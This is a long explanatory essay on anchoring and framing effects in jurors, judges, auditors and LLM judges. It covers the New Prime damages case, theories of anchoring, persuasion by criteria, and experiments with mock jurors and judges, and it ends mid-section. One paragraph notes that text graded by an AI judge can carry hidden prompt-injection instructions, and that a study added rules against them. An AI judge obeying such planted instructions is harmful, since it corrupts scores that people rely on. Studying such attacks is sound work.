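# How suggested numbers and criteria sway human evaluators and AI judges, and which safeguards work for both

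## How suggestions reach an evaluator, and how their effect is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to move toward a number that the person judging has just seen. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, often with general-knowledge questions, but it matters most when an evaluator has to put a number or label on somebody's case, such as a juror setting damages or an auditor rating a fault in a company's controls. In such settings, an interested party (anyone who gains from a particular result) often gets to propose the number first. Companies and researchers now also use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, to do a good deal of scoring and sorting, and the models are shown suggested numbers too. Here, an anchor is any number or label shown before a judgment that may pull the judgment toward it.

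In November 2013, a truck belonging to the company New Prime jackknifed on an icy Texas highway, and four people died in the pileup. At the trial for damages, a lawyer for the families of two victims told the jury about a $71 million fighter jet and a $186 million painting by Mark Rothko. He then asked for two cents for each of the 650 million miles that New Prime's trucks had driven that year, multiplied by the three victims whose families had gone to trial, for a total of $39 million. The jury awarded $38,801,775. Justice Blacklock (2023), in *Sarah Gregory and New Prime, Inc. v. Jaswinder Chohan*, announced the Texas Supreme Court's decision to order a new trial. He could find no basis for the total in the evidence or the arguments other than "unsubstantiated anchoring," a phrase he took from a brief by insurers' associations, which have their own interest in the matter.

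Auditors face a subtler form of suggestion when they judge how serious a fault is in a company's internal controls, the checks that keep errors out of its accounts. Under *AS 2201*, the standard that the US audit regulator (PCAOB) sets for this work, a single "material weakness" means that the company's internal control cannot count as effective. Management therefore has a strong reason to prefer a milder rating, and it often classifies the problem before the auditor does. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, call management the "first mover" and the auditor the second.

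An LLM can receive a suggestion by accident. Some software has one model draft a text and another score it, and sends the draft back for revision until the score is high enough. The score from one round can easily stay in the prompt for the next. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, reproduced this situation by adding a small block of metadata to a grading prompt. One line gave the attempt number and noted that the text was a revision, and the next read "Prior score" followed by a number. The prompt contained no instruction to use that number.

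The Texas lawyer suggested both a number, $39 million, and a criterion for judging the case, the number of miles the company's trucks drive. A suggested number can act as an anchor that pulls an evaluator's answer toward it, while a new criterion changes the question the evaluator is answering. In a separate opinion in the same case, *Sarah Gregory and New Prime, Inc. v. Jaswinder Chohan, et al*, Justice Bland objected mainly to the criterion, because it invited jurors to punish New Prime according to the size of its business when their job was to compensate for grief. A juror who accepted miles driven as the measure could calculate an award by multiplication without being given a number.

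Rewording a criterion is different again. Here the standard stays the same and only its words, order or numbering change, which is what framing means throughout: the same facts or the same standard in a different presentation. A lawyer who asks for $10 an hour for two years of pain asks for practically the same sum as one who asks for $175,000. The best-known demonstration comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. As Kapetanovic and colleagues retell it, participants overwhelmingly preferred a policy that saves 200 of 600 lives to the identical policy described as letting 400 die. (Kapetanovic and colleagues also use "framing" for the note that a text is a revision. That note adds a fact, so it falls outside the word's meaning here.)

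The distinction matters for remedies. Whoever runs an evaluation can often delete a stray number, and can commit to criteria before an interested party offers new ones. Wording is harder to control because every standard must be worded somehow, so the most they can do is check whether a different wording would have led to the same verdict.

### What an LLM judge receives and returns

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate something and return a score, a label or a preference. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a function that maps one or more samples and an "evaluation context" to a result. The context includes the instructions, the criteria, worked examples and the history of the interaction so far. An earlier score reaches the judge as part of that history.

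The half-page grading prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) tells the model to act as a fair judge, describes the task, and provides the original instruction, the response to evaluate and the rubric. The model must write feedback based strictly on the rubric and finish with a whole number from 0 to 4. A rubric is a written set of criteria with instructions for scoring them. It usually includes level descriptions, which explain what points on the scale mean. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a score from 3 up to 4 was "good", from 4 up to 5 "very good", and 5 "excellent". *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several mental skills at once, breaks the ideal response into small criteria that each test one aspect and are scored independently.

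*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two formats besides scoring one response on its own. The judge can compare two responses and pick the better one, or compare a response with a reference answer. A reference answer helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

A language model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The score is the token that appears where the score belongs. On one creative-writing task, Kapetanovic and colleagues recovered these probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With no metadata in the prompt, the model put about 93% on "5" and 7% on "4". It computes these probabilities from everything in the prompt, including the rubric and any leftover line of metadata. A prompt can contain anything a person or a program puts there, whereas a Texas court has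 a rule that confines counsel's argument to the evidence and the other side's arguments, and a judge who can enforce it.

Benchmarks use these scores to rank models; *GIM* has five LLM judges grade every response. In grading, the scores stand in for an examiner's mark. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, gives its judge the exam task, a model solution and a candidate's solution, without revealing who or what wrote the candidate's. It then converts the judge's score out of 100 to the 0-to-18 scale of German law schools. Other judges label data or filter out bad samples before training. In the revision loops that Kapetanovic and colleagues had in mind, a text is revised until it scores 4.0 or more.

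A biased judge can do the most lasting damage when it is used in training. Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, so a judge's score can serve as the reward that shapes the model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) investigates this setting. Suggestions can also come from the text being graded, which may contain hidden instructions to the judge, known as prompt injection. The study's judge prompts include special rules against this, which the researchers added because of patterns they had seen in preliminary runs.

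### Influence and information

Moving toward a suggestion is not always an error. Plaintiffs know things about their injuries that jurors do not, and people with worse injuries may well ask for more. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, who pool 29 studies in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), concede that a juror might be rational to take a demand into account. But they also cite 1996 experiments by Chapman and Bornstein in which a higher demand raised the award without changing the jurors' view of the harm. An earlier score in a prompt can also be worth considering if another competent judge really gave it, because it is then a second opinion. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that seeing earlier scores can help human raters whose individual ratings are noisy.

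A little arithmetic shows how much weight a suggestion can deserve. Say an evaluator's own reading of a case is *x*, with error variance *s*², and the suggestion is *a*, with error variance *t*². If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the best combined estimate is

*x* + *w*(*a* − *x*), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²).

When the suggestion is as reliable as the evaluator, *w* is one half, and the evaluator should move halfway. A less certain evaluator (larger *s*²) should move further. If the number is unrelated to the truth, *w* should be zero. An interested party's number is not right on average, so the evaluator should first subtract the expected exaggeration, but what remains may still deserve some weight. We therefore learn very little from seeing an evaluator move a third of the way toward a suggestion unless we know how much weight the suggestion deserved.

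Real cases seldom show whether a suggestion changed the award. The Texas verdict was about half a percent below $39 million, but nobody can say what the same jury would have awarded without the lawyer's argument. Blacklock found it "not difficult to conclude" that the argument had influenced the result, since the two totals nearly matched and nobody had given the court another explanation for the size of the award. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on a single verdict with nothing to compare it to.

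An experiment can separate a suggested number's influence from the information it carries by randomising which number each evaluator sees. Every evaluator judges the same case, so they can learn nothing about the case from a number chosen at random. With enough evaluators, the groups don't differ in any other way that matters, so any systematic gap between their verdicts is the number's influence.

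Tversky and Kahneman published the classic version in 1974. They asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Before answering, each participant watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100 and said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number. The experimenters had secretly rigged the wheel to stop at either 10 or 65, as *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* recounts. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Psychologists still disagree about why the number on the wheel affected people's answers.

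Participants believed that the wheel's number was a matter of luck, so they had no reason to give it any weight. In the LLM experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues also drew each prior score at random, between 0 and 3.99, but the prompt presented it as a genuine earlier evaluation. A shift in the judge's scores therefore proves that the prior score influenced them. It does not prove that the shift was unreasonable, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the score wasn't a real second opinion. The researchers do not claim that models knowingly follow random values.

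Auditors may rely on management's rating deliberately, or they may be unable to ignore it. Earley and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between these explanations and concluded that the influence was unintentional.

### Measuring the pull

The anchoring index expresses the pull as a fraction of the distance between two anchors:

anchoring index = (typical answer after the high anchor − typical answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

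"Typical" means the mean in some studies and the median in others. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36, so each extra ten points on the wheel raised the median answer by about 3.6 points. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved one for one with it. The index estimates the weight *w* that evaluators gave the number, which should have been zero for a number from a wheel.

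The measure comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They had a separate group answer each question with no anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. This makes questions about very different quantities comparable. It also keeps out absurd anchors, since an enormous anchor inflates the denominator and can make a large shift look small. According to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), people typically score around 0.4 to 0.6. That study applies the index to LLMs but takes its absolute value, because some models moved away from the anchor on a few questions. Without the minus signs, random variation in either direction counts as anchoring, which can only push the average up.

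Many suggestions have no high and low version. For those, researchers usually report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores within the groups spread. It works for a changed criterion as well as for an anchor, but it needs some care with LLM judges. In the results of Kapetanovic and colleagues, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had the largest *d*, 0.71, although its scores fell by only a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's scores fell by 0.7 of a point, but its *d* was 0.44 because its scores were much more spread out to begin with. Among jurors the spread comes largely from people disagreeing with each other, whereas in this experiment it came from one model repeatedly scoring 20 different texts. The same *d* is therefore not quite the same quantity in the two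 settings, and anyone comparing people with LLMs should look at the raw shift too.

The measured effect depends as much on the comparison group as on the formula. An experiment can compare a high anchor with a low one, or an anchor with no anchor. Bystranowski and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.91 in legal studies without an unanchored control group and 0.58 in those with one. This is roughly what one would expect if high and low anchors pull judgments in opposite directions and studies without a control count both pulls. With LLM judges, omitting the control can instead understate the effect. On the creative-writing task mentioned above, GPT-4.1's average score dropped from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included the metadata, but the leading digit was a 4 practically every time, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. An index built only from high and low anchors could easily miss that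 drop.

Categorical verdicts such as "compliant" and "prohibited" can't be averaged, so the effect of a suggestion on them is usually measured as the share that switch to the suggested label.

In LLMs, researchers can also measure influence and information side by side. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) gave language models the classic question about African countries, with the original anchors of 10 and 65, to check that its method could detect the known effect. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) used the true answer multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5 as anchors. Each model was shown both numbers under two descriptions, as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as figures from a "reliable reference source". The study computes an anchoring index for each description on a logarithmic scale, so that errors by the same factor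 count equally in either direction. It then subtracts the random-number index from the reference-source index to get "source selectivity". A model that responded only to information would score zero on the random numbers and above zero on the reference source, while equal indices would mean that the model gave a random number as much weight as a reference figure.

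## Theories of why a suggestion moves a judgment

The rigged wheel experiment showed that an uninformative number can shift an estimate, but several mental processes could cause that shift, and each calls for a different remedy. If the shift occurs because people stop thinking too early, evaluators need more time. If it occurs because the number influences what comes to mind, extra time may only produce more thoughts biased by it. Recent experiments have weakened the case for the best-known explanations.

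### Starting from the number and stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the suggested number, move toward a better answer and stop too soon. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described this "insufficient adjustment" as a loop in which people test whether the current value is plausible, adjust it if it isn't, and stop at the first value that passes. For example, a juror who would find any award from $200,000 to $600,000 fair would stop near $600,000 when coming down from a demand of $2 million, but near $200,000 when going up from an offer of $50,000. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that people may also stop early because they avoid answers that feel extreme.

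The loop is most convincing for numbers that people supply themselves. Someone who doesn't know the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, which they know is too high, and work down. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich found that these adjustments are too small, but that people don't adjust at all from uncertain numbers that somebody else supplies. If so, the theory doesn't explain most of what an interested party does, which is to supply numbers to other people. Later researchers applied the loop to both kinds of number.

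Jacowitz and Kahneman had already found a problem with that broader version. In their study, 15% of the people who saw no anchor guessed below the low anchor's value. When the researchers asked other people whether the true answer was above or below that value, far more than 15% said below. The number had changed people's opinions before they had an estimate to adjust. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, conclude that anchoring can happen without adjustment.

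If people adjust away from an anchor step by step, hurrying them should leave their estimates closer to it. Earlier tests of this prediction disagreed, and none were preregistered. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti et al., 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 898 people in total. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing an anchor that was either double or half the true length. A two-minute limit cut the median time for the task from 266 to 124 seconds, but the gap between estimates after high and low anchors was 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference well within chance. In another experiment, 368 people answered classic trivia questions. Those with a seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average and the rest took 9.9, but the anchors had about the same effect on both groups. Across all four experiments,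 the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

The other two experiments are weaker evidence than they appear, because their unusual answer formats produced no ordinary anchoring for time pressure to strengthen. When people clicked on a line instead of typing a number, their estimates moved away from the anchor, falling by about 56 km when the anchor was raised by 100 km. It is also possible that hurried people adjust faster instead of stopping earlier. Röseler and colleagues don't reject adjustment entirely, but suggest that people may move back and forth, overshooting and then returning, so a few more seconds would not necessarily take them further from the anchor.

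Epley and Gilovich reported that people adjust further from their own starting numbers when someone warns them about the bias. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a record of replications from the open-science group FORRT, lists two attempts to repeat their 2006 study, one that failed and one with mixed results. Neither found that a warning made a difference.

### What the number brings to mind

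In the 1990s, the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different process, selective accessibility. To compare a case with a number, a person briefly supposes that the number is right and searches memory for facts that support it. Those facts remain easier to recall even after the person rejects the number, and they influence the final estimate. In Chapman and Johnson's example of valuing a bus trip, a low anchor may bring to mind hard plastic seats and diesel fumes, while a high one may bring to mind a tour bus with reclining seats and a bar.

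Mussweiler and Strack tested this by asking some people whether Germany's average annual temperature was above or below 5°C, and others whether it was above or below 20°C. People asked about 5°C were then quicker to recognise words like "cold" and "snow", and people asked about 20°C were quicker to recognise words like "hot" and "sun". In another study, a number described as the height of the Brandenburg Gate influenced estimates of its height but not of its width.

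If a suggested number works by leading people to select evidence that fits it, then asking them how the case differs from the number should weaken its effect. Asking how the two are alike should do nothing, because people think of that anyway. Chapman and Johnson found both results, and the first is the reasoning behind the debiasing technique known as considering the opposite. They also found that anchoring got stronger when people had listed features of the item beforehand, presumably because they had more evidence to select from, so studying a case carefully may be poor protection against anchoring.

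The evidence for the selection step has since weakened. Harris and colleagues failed to replicate a key result of the theory in 2019, and Štěpán Bahník reported in 2021 that anchors did not activate examples associated with their values. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified. That may go too far, because prompting people for differences could work for the reason Chapman and Johnson gave even if priming with single words does not. But researchers can no longer safely treat selective accessibility as the standard explanation.

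Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) defend both theories in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, using eye-tracking data from students at Tsinghua University. In an experiment with 31 students, anchors further from the truth led to longer response times, wider pupils and larger adjustments. In another with 97 students, those who saw an anchor searched product reviews and pictures faster, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a search for evidence that agrees with the anchor. Pupil size and eye movements can indicate effort and search speed but not which facts came to mind, so the support for selective accessibility in particular is weak.

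### A different scale for the same opinion

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor distorts the scale a person uses to express an opinion, not the opinion itself. After someone has thought about 800 metres, 300 metres seems short. Their mental picture of the Eiffel Tower hasn't changed, but they now need a larger number to describe it. On this theory, what the number originally described shouldn't matter as long as the scale is the same. Frederick and Mochon found that a price influenced estimates of a camera's price about equally whether people had first compared it with the price of a camera or of a GPS device. The Brandenburg Gate result is evidence against this theory, since height and width are both in metres.

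If an anchor distorts the response scale, the distortion should last only until another number on the same scale replaces it. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had 512 people in Prague compare the sizes of 13 objects, such as local landmarks and the world's longest ship, with random numbers of metres between 1 and 1,000. They then estimated the size of each object in the same order, so twelve other questions came between each anchor and its estimate. Estimates were still about 234 metres higher with the highest anchor than with the lowest. The previous object's anchor should have mattered more if the scale had shifted, but it had no clear effect. Bahník concedes that people may have remembered the original anchors or used a separate mental scale for each object.

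In Chapman and Bornstein's experiments, higher demands did not change jurors' view of the harm. Scale distortion explains this better than its main rival, the theory that higher demands bring the worst injuries to mind. If they had done so, the harm should have looked greater.

### What a speaker's number implies

People usually mention a number for a reason. If a mechanic asks whether you could spend more than $2,000 on a repair, you may reasonably conclude that it costs about that much. The philosopher Paul Grice called such conclusions conversational implicatures. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be relevant, and work out what must be true for the remark to make sense. This explanation of anchoring predicts that a number will lose its influence when the listener knows that nobody chose it. But anchors still swayed Bahník's participants, who had watched a simulated slot machine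 generate each one, and Chapman and Johnson also found anchoring with numbers that were plainly random.

Inference therefore can't explain all of anchoring, but it may add to the effect whenever the speaker could know something relevant, as management and plaintiffs do. The same reasoning could make an absurd demand backfire if listeners take it as a sign that the speaker isn't credible.

Duane Wegener and colleagues (2010) borrowed an explanation from research on attitude change. As Bystranowski and colleagues summarise it, people who aren't thinking carefully may accept a number because they are in a good mood or trust whoever suggested it. People who are thinking carefully can also move toward the number because it affects their reasoning, possibly through selective accessibility. The theory mainly describes when each process operates. Trust alone can't explain the classic result, in which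 the number came from a wheel of fortune. The theory implies that the same suggestion could influence a tired evaluator and an attentive one for different reasons, and that telling the tired one to concentrate might only change the reason the suggestion works.

Bystranowski and colleagues suspected in 2021 that selective accessibility and scale distortion each explain only some cases. Later experiments make it more likely that this is true of all these theories. "Anchoring" describes a pattern in people's answers, and more than one process may produce it.

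### How jurors arrive at a dollar figure

Jurors have to convert an injury or a wrong into an amount of money, but they don't learn how to do this in everyday life. Bystranowski and colleagues describe three models of how jurors do it, each with a point where a suggested number can influence the process.

Kahneman and colleagues (1998) developed the shared outrage model for punitive damages, the money a court awards to punish a defendant. In this model, jurors' outrage at the defendant's conduct combines with the harm done to produce an intention to punish. People largely agree up to this point, but the amounts become erratic when jurors have to express their intention in dollars, a scale with no upper end. An anchor matters because it gives jurors a reference point that the scale otherwise lacks.

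Reid Hastie (2011) extended the idea to legal awards in general with his "intention plus anchor" model. The decision-maker forms an intention to compensate or punish, takes a number from the case (people very rarely invent one), and adjusts it based on the instructions and any aggravating or mitigating facts. The anchor distorts the result because each new fact moves the figure too little (insufficient adjustment) and because facts that agree with the number are easier to recall (selective accessibility). The recent evidence against these two mechanisms is therefore also evidence against the model.

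Valerie Hans and Valerie Reyna (2011) start from the idea that people remember both exact details and a rough meaning, or gist, and that jurors reason mostly with the gist. In their account, a juror first decides whether the plaintiff deserves damages at all, then whether the damages should be low, medium or high, and only then looks for a number that fits. "A million dollars" might fit "high" simply because it sounds like a lot of money. Unlike a pure theory of scale distortion, their theory implies that a number with some meaning in the case should influence jurors more than an arbitrary one.

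In the outrage and gist models, a juror can understand a case well and still name a bad figure, because the error arises in turning that understanding into a number. Rubrics make that step easier. A scale from 0 to 4 has an upper limit, and descriptions of each level leave less room for an irrelevant number to influence the score. If these models are right, anchors should distort dollar awards more than marks out of five.

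### Persuading with a criterion

None of these theories covers a suggested criterion, such as the miles driven in the Texas trial. The economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, offer a theory of how someone can persuade without adding a single fact. The persuader proposes a "model", meaning a way of reading facts that the listener already has. The listener adopts it if it makes those facts more probable than the listener's own reading does:

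Pr(*h* | *m*) ≥ Pr(*h* | *m*′)

Here *h* is the known history, *m* is the persuader's reading and *m*′ is the listener's. Each probability is an average over what the listener believed before seeing the history.

The 2019 working paper by Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrates the rule with an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and assumes that a single rate governed all five start-ups. The investor's forecast for the sixth is then (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57%. A persuader suggests that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three results count. This raises the forecast to (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%. The exact sequence of results has probability 1/60 under a single rate and 1/12 under the persuader's story. Because the story makes the results five times as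 likely, the investor adopts it, even if a single rate did govern all five start-ups.

The persuader has an unfair advantage because they choose where to put the break after seeing the results. The investor in the theory makes no allowance for this or for the persuader's motives. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that their main results still hold if listeners demand a better fit from biased sources. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) includes an even stricter "sophisticated" listener, who accepts a causal story only when the data rule out every alternative. Even a naive listener can be persuaded only so far, because a reading that makes the facts unsurprising also gives the listener less reason to change their mind. For example, one successful free throw won't convince anyone that a player is the next LeBron James, since ordinary players often make free throws.

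Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory by pairing advisers with investors. Both saw ten years of a fictional company's successes and failures and knew that its chief executive had changed once, but not when. The adviser sent the investor an account of when the change came and how likely success was before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor became optimistic, and others if the investor became pessimistic. Investors' estimates moved in the direction their adviser wanted, even though the advisers had no more information than the investors. The effect was modest, at 4.8 percentage points according to *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025), the plan for a follow-up.

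As the theory predicts, investors became 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the adviser's account when the researchers improved the fit of a competing account without changing its forecast. Yet when one of the two accounts was true, investors still chose the adviser's 49% of the time, close to chance. Barron and Fries also tried to protect investors in versions of the experiment where the adviser knew the truth. Neither revealing the adviser's incentives nor asking investors for their own estimate first brought the average investor closer to the truth.

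A criterion can work the same way. Suppose everyone agrees that candidate A scores 9 for technical skill and 5 for teamwork, and that candidate B scores 6 and 9.

| | Skill | Teamwork | Total with weights 0.7 / 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 / 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Candidate B | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 8.1 |

If *w* is the weight on skill, A's lead over B is 3*w* − 4(1 − *w*), or 7*w* − 4. A wins whenever *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, B wins by 7.5 to 7.0, so a supporter of A can reverse the result by arguing for raising the weight on skill from 0.50 to 0.58. This change is small enough to pass as a matter of emphasis, and rechecking the scores would reveal no error.

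Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule applies here only by analogy, because their listener predicts an outcome, and no outcome makes one set of weights more probable than another. An evaluator has to compare the proposed weights with something else, such as the job description, earlier hiring decisions or a feeling about who is better. Someone who already knows the scores can choose weights that produce the winner they prefer and then look for a reason to justify them.

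Fixing the weights before anyone sees the candidates removes that advantage, but it still matters who fixes them. Aina's *Tailored Stories* analyses persuaders who must supply their interpretations before they know what the listener will observe, and who may supply several. These persuaders can still influence what the listener believes. An interested party that writes the criteria in advance, or gets several sets accepted, may therefore keep much of its influence.

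### What the theories imply for safeguards

Whichever theory is right, keeping the number from the evaluator should prevent anchoring. The theories imply different remedies once the evaluator has seen it.

| Explanation | What should help | What should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | More time and effort, or a rival number on the other side | Explaining where the number came from |
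| Selective accessibility | Listing ways in which the case differs from the number | Thinking harder about the case in general |
| Scale distortion | Ranking cases, or using other numbers on the same scale just before answering | Arguing against the number |
| Attitude change | Hiding the source from inattentive evaluators, and giving attentive ones good counterarguments | Urging everyone to concentrate |
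| Inference from the speaker's choice | Revealing that the number is random or that the speaker has an interest | Repeating the facts of the case |
| A supplied criterion | Having someone neutral fix criteria and weights before the scores exist | Hiding suggested totals |

The experiments by Röseler and colleagues make extra time look like the weakest of these ideas.

### Which theories could describe a language model

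An LLM judge that returns only a score writes no steps that could show adjustment from an earlier score. A judge that writes out its reasoning could start from an earlier score and adjust it up or down. A researcher could look for this in the text, although the written reasoning may not reflect what determined the score.

Selective accessibility has a more natural counterpart in AI judges, since an earlier score in the prompt could change which features of an essay affect the verdict. Researchers can look for such changes inside the model, or they can have the judge write its feedback before it receives the earlier score. If a low score works by making faults more prominent, writing the feedback first should weaken the effect. To test for something like scale distortion, they could ask the judge to choose between two essays instead of scoring them, because a distorted scale should change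 the scores but not the choice.

The inference theory is the easiest to apply to AI judges, because it only requires the model to treat what is in the prompt as relevant, and people usually write prompts that contain relevant information. It may also explain why low and high earlier scores had much the same effect on GPT-4.1 in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues. Under the adjustment theory, the lower score should have had a stronger effect. A judge that had concluded "this is a revision, so the text had problems" would behave much as GPT-4.1 did, though the experiment tested only one model on one task.

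A source's credibility, one of the cues in the attitude-change theory, can appear in a prompt, but mood, another cue, has no obvious equivalent. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that received persuasive messages, and found that in most cases the models updated their beliefs by taking in the sender's information. Those messages contained new information, so we can't tell from this result whether a model would also accept a new interpretation of facts it already had.

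Unlike a juror or an investor, an LLM judge usually doesn't have to be persuaded that skill deserves a weight of 0.7, because its prompt instructs it to apply the rubric. Adoption by fit becomes relevant only if a criterion comes from somewhere else, such as the essay the judge is grading. Otherwise, whoever writes the rubric decides between A and B, because a judge that follows its instructions perfectly will choose whichever one the rubric favors.

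## Experiments with jurors and judges

In experiments on anchoring in court, researchers usually give people a short written case, called a vignette, and ask them to set an award or a sentence. Everyone reads the same facts except for one number, which the researchers vary. Members of the public play the jurors. Researchers often test judges at training conferences, where they can give dozens of them the same case at once.

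### Mock jurors and the plaintiff's demand

In Chapman and Bornstein's 1996 paper, *The More You Ask For, the More You Get*, mock jurors read about a personal injury lawsuit in which the plaintiff's lawyer requested one of several amounts, including $20,000, $5 million and $1 billion. Awards rose with the request, even at $1 billion, according to Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie's *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015). The request also affected how confident jurors were that the defendant had caused the injury. Their confidence was 26.4% when the plaintiff wanted $20,000 and 43.9% when the plaintiff wanted $5 million, according to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, which gives the sample as 56 people.

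The exact percentages aren't very reliable because only 56 people were split among several requests. Their direction is still interesting because scale distortion can't explain it. That theory fits the finding that higher demands didn't change jurors' view of the harm, but a belief about who caused an injury has no dollar scale to distort. Jurors may have inferred that a lawyer who asks for $5 million has a strong case.

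The wording of a demand can matter as much as its size. McAuliff and Bornstein (2010) had a lawyer request nearly the same compensation for two years of pain in four ways: $175,000, $7,300 a month, $240 a day or $10 an hour. The lump sum and the hourly rate produced the highest awards. Rachlinski and colleagues suggest that people compare the hourly and monthly figures with wages, so $10 an hour seems modest while $7,300 a month seems like a good salary.

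Legislatures sometimes cap damages to restrain juries, but a cap also gives jurors a number to consider. Robbennolt and Studebaker (1999) tested this with punitive damages. Englich (2006) reports in *Blind or Biased?* that high caps in their study made awards larger and more variable than they were without a cap. A cap still rules out the largest awards, so the distortion occurs mostly in cases worth far less than the maximum.

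Valerie Reyna, Valerie Hans and colleagues (2015) tested whether it matters what a number refers to. Their mock jurors read about a car accident and then a remark by an imaginary jury foreman that included a dollar figure. Some jurors were told the figure was a national median income, and others that the same figure was the cost of renovating a courtroom. According to the summary in *From Meaning to Money* (Hans, Helm and Reyna, 2018), large and small income figures led to clearly different awards, and those awards varied less than the awards of jurors who saw a renovation cost or no figure. The renovation cost also influenced awards, but its influence depended on whether the foreman called the amount large or small.

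Hans and colleagues then ran a follow-up with 154 people in which nobody described the figure as large or small. A large income figure raised awards and a small one lowered them, while large and small renovation costs made no significant difference, though a study this small could have missed a modest effect. The awards that jurors themselves considered "medium" varied the most, and being good with numbers didn't predict how much people awarded.

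The gist theory predicts this. Hans and colleagues conclude that courts could help jurors by giving them meaningful numbers. However, lawyers can also use meaningful numbers to help their own side, and they have a lot of freedom in choosing them, since a year's income and the price of a fighter jet both mean something to a juror.

### Figures that judges are supposed to ignore

Unlike most jurors, judges know the rules that exclude certain numbers from a decision. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested whether judges can follow these rules. The judges read about a badly injured plaintiff suing a defendant who had admitted liability, and imagined that they had presided over the settlement talks. In one version, some judges learned that the plaintiff had been willing to settle for $175,000. In another, some learned that the plaintiff would take no less than $10 million. The materials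 reminded every judge that the law forbids using such information at trial. Judges who knew the low figure still awarded less than judges who knew no figure, and those who knew the high figure awarded more. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* reports a 172% increase in awards for what appears to be the $10 million version.

These judges broke a rule, but they did not necessarily reason badly. A plaintiff's willingness to accept $175,000 is evidence of what the claim is worth, even though the law excludes it. The experiment therefore measures how well judges can disregard a number when told to, which is a different skill from recognising a worthless number.

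The same team has tried several other numbers on judges, and Rachlinski and colleagues describe the results:

- Federal magistrate judges ruled on a motion to dismiss a case because it was supposedly worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Almost all of them rejected the motion, yet they went on to award an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who never saw it.
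- Bankruptcy judges set a new interest rate on a trucker's loan. They chose a higher one if they knew that the original rate was 21%, despite a reminder that the Supreme Court considers the original rate irrelevant.
- Administrative law judges decided what a woman should receive for mental anguish after her employer wrongly fired her. She mentioned a similar plaintiff on a "court TV show". When she added that this person had won $415,300, the median award rose from $6,250 to $50,000. Asking the judges to explain their decisions did not reduce the effect.

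The motion to dismiss is the most worrying of these because it's easy to copy. A defendant can file one, lose, and still owe nearly $370,000 less. But Rachlinski and colleagues concede that the judges could have learned something from nearly all of these numbers. The motion might have meant that the defendant sincerely thought the claim was small, and the award on television might have suggested that such cases are more serious than they look.

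### Prosecutors' demands and loaded dice

In German criminal trials, the prosecutor proposes a specific sentence before the judge decides. Englich and Mussweiler (2001), in *Sentencing Under Uncertainty*, gave criminal trial judges the file of a rape case and varied the proposed sentence. The judges' sentences moved toward the proposal, even when it came from a first-year computer science student. Experienced judges' sentences shifted as much as those of inexperienced judges.

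A student's proposal could contain a little information, so *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tried to use numbers that contained none. In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. The prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and the instructions explained that this number was random. The participants first said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence. Those who saw nine months gave higher sentences.

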